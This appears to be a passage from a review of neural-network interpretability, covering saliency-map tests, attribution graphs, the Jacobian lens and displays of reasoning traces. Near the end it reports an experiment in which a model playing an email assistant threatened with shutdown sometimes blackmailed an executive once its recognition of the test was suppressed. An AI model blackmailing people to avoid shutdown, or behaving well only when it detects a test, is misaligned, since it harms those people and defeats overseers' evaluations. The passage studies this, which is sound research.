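| Gradient | It changed |
| Grad-CAM | It changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The bird stayed visible, but positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original |
| Guided Backpropagation | It hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation | It hardly changed |

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise the shuffled labels. The results were similar. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned only arbitrary labels.

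Gradient × input shows how this can happen. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every pixel outside the digit has a brightness of zero. The map is therefore zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. Viewers who see a neatly outlined bird may take the outline as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

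Failing the test is strong evidence that a map can't explain what a network has learned, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can. A method that coloured pixels at random, with the network's weights as the starting point for its random numbers, would pass easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises the concern that scrambling the weights may make gradients noisier, in which case a map could change because of the noise. It also suggests that results depend on the method of scrambling, although Adebayo and colleagues obtained the same results with two kinds of random numbers.

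Another objection is that a scrambled network's structure still makes it respond to edges, so a faithful map of it might look somewhat like the original. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map could reveal something about the network's structure, but this would not help anyone trying to find out what the network learned.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image network and finds that the maps change greatly. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are the regions the model really uses, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

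Other tests also have problems. One gives the network only the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how well the network recovers its original prediction. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports scores on chest X-rays of 0.735 for a variant of integrated gradients, 0.683 for parts chosen at random and 0.594 for Grad-CAM. Yet Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused to the researchers, who advise caution with the measure. Either the maps were unfaithful or the measure was unsuitable, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. *Saliency-Bench* offers a standard evaluation procedure with annotated images, but comparing heatmaps with people's annotations tests how well they match human reasoning (plausibility), not faithfulness. Researchers can therefore rule out some methods, but they have no agreed test that shows a heatmap to be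 faithful.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Selvaraju and colleagues found that people could use heatmaps to judge networks. They showed 54 people maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the more accurate network scored 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Both methods later failed the scrambling test. The two networks also had different structures, which alone may have made their maps look different. Because both answers were always correct, the study did not test whether people can spot a mistake.

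Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*. They recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of four explanation methods, with 50 people in each study. Many tasks used photographs of birds because few participants would know the species. The researchers also hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps barely helped them tell the two apart. This does not prove that the maps made people more trusting, because there was no group without heatmaps.

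In the other main task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to choose the correct species. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Some participants also had to say which species the network had chosen.

| Grad-CAM, bird photographs | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Identified the network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

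When the network was wrong, people identified the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing, but they could still identify the network's choice more than half the time. The heatmaps thus gave people some indication of which answer the network favoured, but almost none of whether that answer was correct. The maps are not necessarily at fault, because a faithful map of a mistaken prediction shows the evidence that led to the mistake, and someone who cannot identify birds has no way of knowing that the evidence is poor.

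Bird experts might do better, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were far from real use. The participants still valued explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Locating disease in chest X-rays

Radiologists have the knowledge to judge a highlighted region, and companies that sell software for reading chest X-rays often include heatmaps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with human experts on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others did the same to show how well people agree. The networks had learned only which findings each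 image contained, not where they were.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Its hit rate, meaning how often its hottest point fell inside the reference outline, was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The area it outlined overlapped with the reference significantly less than the radiologists' did for five findings, and significantly more for two. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is part of the cause, because Grad-CAM's grid of 14 by 14 squares has to stretch over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each square covers roughly 143 pixels in each direction, which could hide a small lesion completely.

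A network can be good at detecting something while its heatmap highlights something else. When detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks scored 0.969 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the hottest point of the heatmap was on the device only about 36% of the time.

This could mean that the heatmap misrepresented a network that was using the device, or that it correctly showed a network using something else, such as another sign that the patient was seriously ill. Saporta and colleagues stress that their comparison cannot distinguish these cases, because the reference outlines show where the finding is, not what the network used. A doctor could therefore reject a sound prediction because of a bad map, or blame the map when the network relied on the wrong evidence. The researchers conclude that heatmaps are not reliable enough to validate individual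 clinical decisions.

### Finding shortcuts

Heatmaps are more useful to developers checking whether a model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. It classified only 82% of new test images correctly. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

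The heatmap showed only which part of the image affected the model's decision. Identifying gender as the problem also required looking at the pattern of errors and counting the training images.

A printed label or watermark would be easier to catch. Suppose a hospital that treats very sick patients stamps its name in the corner of every X-ray, and a network learns to predict disease from the stamp. Heat in that corner would be a clear warning, even on a coarse map, because the corner shows no part of the body. The developer could then cover the stamp and run the network again. If the prediction changes, the network was using the stamp.

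If the corner of the heatmap were cool, the network might still be using a shortcut there, since the map might not accurately reflect how the network reached its decision. Some shortcuts also aren't in any particular part of the image. If the hospital's machine made all its images slightly darker, the network could use the overall brightness, and no patch would stand out on the heatmap. To find this shortcut, the developer would have to already suspect brightness and test whether changing it affects the network's output.

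## How can a decision be traced inside a neural network?

A heatmap leaves out the steps between a network's layers. To trace them, researchers have to find parts of the network that respond to something recognisable and work out how those parts affect one another.

### How image features combine

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an early display of this kind for InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It treats each filter as a detector for one feature, such as fur or a car wheel. To show what a filter detects, it uses feature visualisation, in which software adjusts an artificial image until the filter responds to it as strongly as possible. These images can be hard to interpret, so the display pairs them with real photographs.

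Summit summarises a whole class of photographs in four steps:

1. For each photograph, it finds the filters that respond most strongly, and it counts how often each filter is among them.
2. For each filter, it finds the filters in the previous layer that contributed most to its response.
3. It treats filters as points and contributions as links, then uses PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, to select the filters that matter most for the class.
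4. It draws the selected filters layer by layer, with larger pictures for filters that matter in more photographs and thicker lines for stronger influences.

Hohman and colleagues called the result an attribution graph. In the graph for white wolves, detectors for fur, ears and eyes feed into detectors for faces and bodies. InceptionV1 also recognises tench, a yellow-brown fish, accurately, but the graph for tench shows that it relies partly on a filter that responds to hands holding a fish. That filter draws on others for scales, people and fish. The training photographs presumably include many anglers with their catch.

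The graph is more informative than a heatmap, which could have highlighted the hands without showing that the network combines them with the fish. But the graph describes the class as a whole, so it would be the same for a tench photographed alone under water. It also shows only which filters respond strongly together, not what would happen if someone switched off the hand filter.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

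A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. The MLP's units are the neurons that researchers would ideally draw as the points of a graph.

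Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and has to represent three concepts that rarely occur together. It could represent Texas by activating the first neuron, basketball by activating the second, and acronyms by activating both. Each concept has a distinct activation pattern, but someone who looks only at the first neuron will see it respond to both Texas and acronyms.

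In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the neurons with a much larger set of units called features. They trained the features to do the same job as the MLPs while keeping only a few active at a time, so that each is more likely to stand for one thing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, their largest set had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

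### Building an attribution graph

The trained replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In symbols,

*aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)* and *ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ*

where *xₖ* is the list of numbers at layer *k*, *Eₖ* is a table of learned weights that detects features in it, and *aₖ* is the activity of those features. JumpReLU sets any activity below a threshold to zero. *Dₖₗ* holds the weights with which features from layer *k* contribute to layer *l*, and the sum covers all layers up to *l*. Training brings *ŷₗ* as close as possible to the real MLP output and penalises having many features active.

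Letting features skip layers makes the graph simpler. When the model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. But it hid a pattern in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other, so the simpler graph misrepresents the original model if the model does work this way.

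With the transcoder trained, Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph for one prompt and one output token:

1. They run the prompt through the model and note which features are active.
2. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, so that the result matches the original model exactly.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its numbers. With these fixed, doubling a feature's activity doubles its direct effect on later features.
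4. They calculate an arrow from each active feature to each later feature it affects, and to the output.

The size of an arrow from source *s* to target *t* is

*Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ*

where *aₛ* is the source's activity and *wₛₜ* is the linear weight between them, added up over every direct route. Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the answer "DAG". Its arrow is 3. If another feature contributes −1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the target receives 2.5 in total, and it is active if 2.5 is above its threshold. The arrows into a feature therefore account for its activity completely, though the part that comes from errors has no explanation.

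### Making the graph small enough to read

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph. It first rescales the arrows, ignoring their signs, so that those entering each node add up to 1. If *A* is the table of rescaled arrows, then *A²* gives the strength of all two-step paths, *A³* of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

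*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. If "Digital" supplies half the input to a feature for the letter D, and that feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, the path contributes 0.2. The software keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.

Ameisen and colleagues show how much this leaves unexplained for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph. Errors and deleted nodes count as unexplained.

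| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

In general, the default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. In the interactive display, an analyst clicks on a node to see what feeds into it, what it affects, examples of text that activate it and the output tokens it promotes. The analyst uses this information to label the node. The analyst can also pin nodes to a smaller diagram and group them into supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters here, so Ameisen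 and colleagues grouped the three features into one supernode.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used the method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=". The graph shows separate paths that work in parallel:

- One path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5.
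- Other paths estimate the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 30 and near 59, for example, contribute to a feature for sums near 92.

Features for sums ending in 95 combine the two kinds of information, and the model answers 95. Schools teach a different method, which is to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason for such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. If *f(x, y)* is the feature's total for *x + y*, measured from the threshold, then

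*f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)*

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then wrongly respond to 1+3 or 2+4. The model needs an intermediate step, and the table entries provide one.

The model might still not use such a table. In a review of later work on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues noted evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. The graphs do not recover this structure. The transcoder has to reproduce the model's outputs with a few separate features, so it may break a smooth shape into many small pieces that each look like a table entry.

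### Testing the drawing

Because of the error terms, the version of the model that the graph describes always gives the same answer as the original model. A matching answer is therefore not evidence that the graph shows the steps the original model took. The graph can be tested by changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether the effects match the arrows.

Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual activity. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, which does not fit the same pattern because 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

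Both wrong answers still begin with 9, which is good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately. If the intervention had simply damaged the model, the tens digit would probably have changed too. The experiment is weaker evidence about exactly how the model computes the last digit.

Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature when the first was removed. The graphs are much less reliable across many layers. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew from layer to layer.

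The tests were also fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only whether other features went up or down, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They kept attention frozen during the tests, as they had when drawing the graphs. In a more demanding test, researchers would choose the layers in advance, predict the size of the effect, and compare the measured effect with that of suppressing unrelated features.

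### What the graphs leave out

Without the error terms, the transcoder is a poor substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. With their largest transcoder, it did in 50% of cases. They left out cases that the original model got wrong, as well as easy cases, in which it was more than 80% confident. The match may be higher on ordinary text, which includes those easy cases.

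For some prompts, there are too many error terms to trace the decision. One user asked for a program to search for passwords and disguised the request by scrambling its spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, which have no incoming arrows. Better transcoders reduce the problem only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts using the replacement score, the share of influence from the input to the output that never passes through an error term. The best design scored 0.04 higher than a standard one.

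Freezing attention leaves a different kind of gap, because the graph does not show why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" next to 1945, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

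The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can be decisive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up a fact about an unfamiliar person, it may be because the features for declining failed to activate, but the graph would omit those features by default.

Each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, because it can show how a model adds two particular numbers but does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

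### How much of the diagram is the analyst's work?

Most readers see a diagram of a few labelled boxes joined by arrows. Software calculates the arrows between individual features, but people write the labels, decide which features belong together and choose which boxes to show. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found that no method could produce all the groups they needed. They also left out parts they considered necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply only to the larger, unsimplified graphs.

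Labelling features is error-prone even when the subject is simple. Ameisen and colleagues, working only from examples of text, thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could correct the label because there are only 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, so they could check the feature on all of them. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a refusal feature would be much harder to catch.

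Grouping also involves judgement because features are often narrower than the idea an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features for different prompts, and readers could mistake it for a single part of the model.

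The diagrams are still not arbitrary, because they can be tested. Suppressing the "ends in 6" group changed the last digit of the model's answer but not the tens digit, as one would expect from the addition diagram. A badly chosen group would often fail such a test. But an intervention can confirm that a box has the expected effect without showing that its label is right or that the omitted boxes do not matter. It would help to have two analysts label and group the same graph independently, because differences between their diagrams would show readers which parts depend on a person's interpretation.

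*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes software that groups features and helps label the groups. This saves labour and makes the groups and labels repeatable, though they can still be wrong.

Other groups have reproduced many of the original findings. According to Lindsey and colleagues, researchers have drawn such graphs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, all much smaller than leading models. The mechanisms they found were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to models that generate images.

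### Adding attention

How strongly a model attends from one position to another depends on multiplying two lists of numbers, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Each list is roughly a sum of contributions from features, so the product splits into pairs:

*(q₁ + q₂ + …) · (k₁ + k₂ + …) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + …*

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the pair that joins "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt" should have a large value. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention in terms of these interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. This is difficult because there are so many pairs. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs to consider for every attention head.

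OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention heads as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces the replacement units and uses them to trace how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence, as in "Aunt Sally". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a display of the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, in which triangles represent the attention units and circles represent the ordinary features. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another, which the earlier graphs did not show.

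Researchers can also change the model so that there are fewer attention connections to draw. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to push most of these connections to zero. A graph accounting for 90% of the effects between features then needed 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than before. But this graph explains the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may reach the same answer differently.

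*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive display of how a single attention head behaves across many texts. This helps researchers label the head, since a pattern in one prompt may be a small part of what it does.

### Going back to neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the replacement features are necessary. They traced the original neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, so they did not need to train a transcoder and avoided the errors an imperfect copy introduces.

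Their main test used grammar. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They selected the neurons with the largest attributions and set all the others to their average activity. They measured the result as

*faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))*

where *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the model with only the selected neurons working normally and *∅* is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with all neurons averaged and 3.8 for the selected ones, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging only the selected neurons to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures.

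The result from Arora and colleagues seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders gave much better graphs than neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to method. Ameisen and colleagues had set weakly active neurons to zero, whereas Arora and colleagues kept all the neurons and improved the attribution method. Their result shows that a small number of neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

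In the second example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The software found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

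Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not affect the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The case study supports the two-step account and agrees with an earlier graph of how a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the same question. But fewer than one in ten of the important neurons appear in the final diagram, and people chose them partly because their descriptions made sense, which favours a tidy explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of important neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built software that automates more of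 the process.

### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows intermediate results as words instead of drawing the steps between them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the method. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the model's activity would affect its final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts, which gives a table of numbers *J*. To read the activity *h* at some point in the text, they calculate

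*lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))*

where *norm* rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer into token scores, and *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging matters because it separates a general tendency to mention something from the way one prompt happens to use it.

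The display is a grid with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the top-ranked word, and users can pin a word to see where it ranks highly. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

Another prompt was a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the expected new answer became the model's first choice after such swaps 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

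Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the pattern for "ant" simply contained some of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A word can appear in the grid without affecting the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the grid about equally often in all these tasks, so a viewer could not have told from the display which tasks depended on it.

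The grid can also lack words for information the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke them at about the right place, which requires keeping track of the length. But numbers appeared in the grid only when the researchers asked a question that depended on the count.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so a reader has to put "prompt" and "injection" together. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. By itself, it lists concepts without showing how they relate, whereas an attribution graph can show that one feature led to another. But the lens takes much less work, because it needs no transcoder or manually written labels. Neuronpedia provides ready-made lenses for 36 models with public weights, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

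Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, links to commentary the company invited from outside experts. One reviewer, an interpretability specialist, found the swaps convincing and reproduced several results with colleagues on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considered the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and expected it to miss some concepts and show others that were not there.

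The reviewer was more doubtful about an experiment on whether models behave well because they recognise a test. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model never blackmailed the executive, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words. Anthropic suggests that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. But suppressing these patterns also makes the model less likely to write the words, and a model that has just written that a scenario looks fake may continue differently from one that has not. The experiment shows that the patterns affect behaviour, but not how much of the effect comes from recognising the test and how much from the change in what the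 model writes.

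## Does drawing a language model's reasoning help people find its mistakes?

Tracing a decision inside a network takes special software and a lot of labour, but anyone with access to a language model's reasoning trace can read it. The main obstacle is length. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions. Designers have therefore tried turning traces into diagrams, hoping that people will follow them more easily and notice wrong steps.

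### From text to diagram

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use a question about a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long. Each tile measures 6 inches, and the task is to find the area in square feet. The right answer is 50. Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
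2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. 60 inches is 6 feet.
4. 120 inches is 10 feet.
5. The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet.
6. Let me check that. 120 ÷ 12 = 10, so it is right.

The mistake is in step 3, because 60 inches is 5 feet. Software can turn the trace into a diagram in five stages:

- Split the text into steps, for instance at each line break.
- Label each step by what it does. Steps 1 to 5 work out an answer, and step 6 checks it.
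- Infer the links between steps. Step 3 depends on step 1, and step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4.
- Summarise groups of steps, for instance as "converts both sides to feet, multiplies them and checks the result".
- Draw the steps as boxes, bars or points, usually with a way to open the original text.

The diagram could help a reader find the mistake, because the arrow from "60 inches" to "6 feet" is a separate claim that the reader can test. But the summary could make the mistake harder to find, because it suggests that the model checked the whole calculation when it checked only the length.

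A second language model often does the labelling, linking and summarising, and it can add errors. Felder and colleagues' tool, ReTrace, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to process traces written by DeepSeek-R1. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 works out that someone needs another $5 to buy a wallet, then repeats the sum and rereads the question, and neither check changes anything. Gemini labelled both passages "correction", although that label is only for fixes and the labelling scheme has another, "re-examine", for repeated checks. In its summary, Gemini also added the opinion that the model had "rigorously verified" its answer. Someone who read only the labels and the summary could wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-R1 had made errors and caught them.

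ReTrace lets viewers open the original text behind every label, so they can find such errors if they look. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose the same safeguard for whole conversations. They also want researchers to compare the software's links with links that people identify before crediting a diagram with helping anyone. Even a correct link shows only how two passages relate, not that one step led to the other inside the network.

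### Trees, timelines and argument maps

*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) presents a tool that instructs the model to write its reasoning with tags marking each step and its place in the structure. Fixed rules, rather than a second model, then convert the tags into a diagram. This conversion nearly always works if the model has used the tags properly.

In one type of tree, the model proposes several approaches and gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the path with the highest total is chosen. In an example about how a journalist could become a book editor, a path through freelance editing scored 1.8 (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5) and a path through a qualification and an internship scored 2.2 (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8). The tree makes the two paths easy to compare, but the scores are text the model generated rather than measurements. The model might also reason differently when it does not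 have to fill in a tree. Li and colleagues have not run a controlled study with users.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree of topics that users can edit, add to or delete from before the model writes its answer. If someone asks where to travel over spring break, the tree might have a branch for beach destinations, with a smaller branch for quiet beaches. The tool also pauses to ask users about their circumstances when needed. In a study, 16 participants reported having more control and a better grasp of the model's assumptions than with a simpler editable display. The approach suits questions that depend on personal priorities, where the mistake is often a wrong assumption about the user.

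ReTrace offers two displays, both based on the phases that DeepSeek-R1's traces usually follow: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, sometimes checking it, and giving the answer. One display shows each phase as a block, which opens to reveal smaller blocks and then the original text. The blocks start out the same size, so a phase with three steps looks as important as one with 300. The other display is a timeline in which a phase's length is proportional to its number of steps, so a short phase can become so narrow that people overlook it.

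Felder and colleagues also tried a box-and-arrow diagram with four experts but dropped it because, for dense traces, it had no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom.

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an argument map, which shows how a conclusion is supposed to follow from the evidence rather than the order in which the model wrote its text. Arrows run from premises to intermediate conclusions and on to the final answer, with different colours for support and objections. Each box holds only a few words. Users can point at a box to read the full sentence, and can hide or open branches.

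### Planted mistakes in arithmetic

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people find more mistakes with interactive displays. They used four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems, from a dataset whose creators had planted errors and marked the faulty steps. There were nine kinds of error, including wrong unit conversions, missing steps and invented facts.

The researchers analysed results from 125 university students. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, nine of them wrong, and had to identify the faulty step in any solution they rejected. The first group read plain text. The second saw text that appeared one step at a time, the third saw lines resembling computer code, and the fourth saw a graph in which arrows joined the quantities.

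| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. They judged about one more solution in ten correctly with the graph. No two formats differed significantly in time.

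The graph itself may not have helped much, because its lead over the other interactive formats could be due to chance. Unlike the plain text, the interactive formats all placed the problem next to the solution, listed the important quantities and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Most also revealed the solution one step at a time. Any of these features could have helped, and the study did not test them separately.

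A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. Some of the difference in the first column could therefore come from students being more suspicious rather than better at judging solutions. The second column is better evidence, since a suspicious student would still have to find the mistake. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about whether the displays also make people reject good reasoning.

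The paper's statistics also appear to contain an error. Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same overall test result for three different measures (accuracy, finding the faulty step, and time), which is very unlikely. The comparisons between individual formats have their own statistics.

### Understanding a long trace

Felder and colleagues studied real traces, which are much more repetitive than the arithmetic solutions. DeepSeek-R1 had written the traces for a sum, a question about a historical passage and a logic puzzle, and checking made up between 45% and 88% of the steps. The researchers recruited 18 people through a university mailing list, and each person examined three traces, one as plain text, one as nested blocks and one as a timeline.

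| Measure | Plain text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's summary, out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking, in percentage points | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Workload, where lower is better | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| People who found where the model became confident, out of 18 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who correctly judged the final answer, out of 18 | 17 | 17 | 16 |

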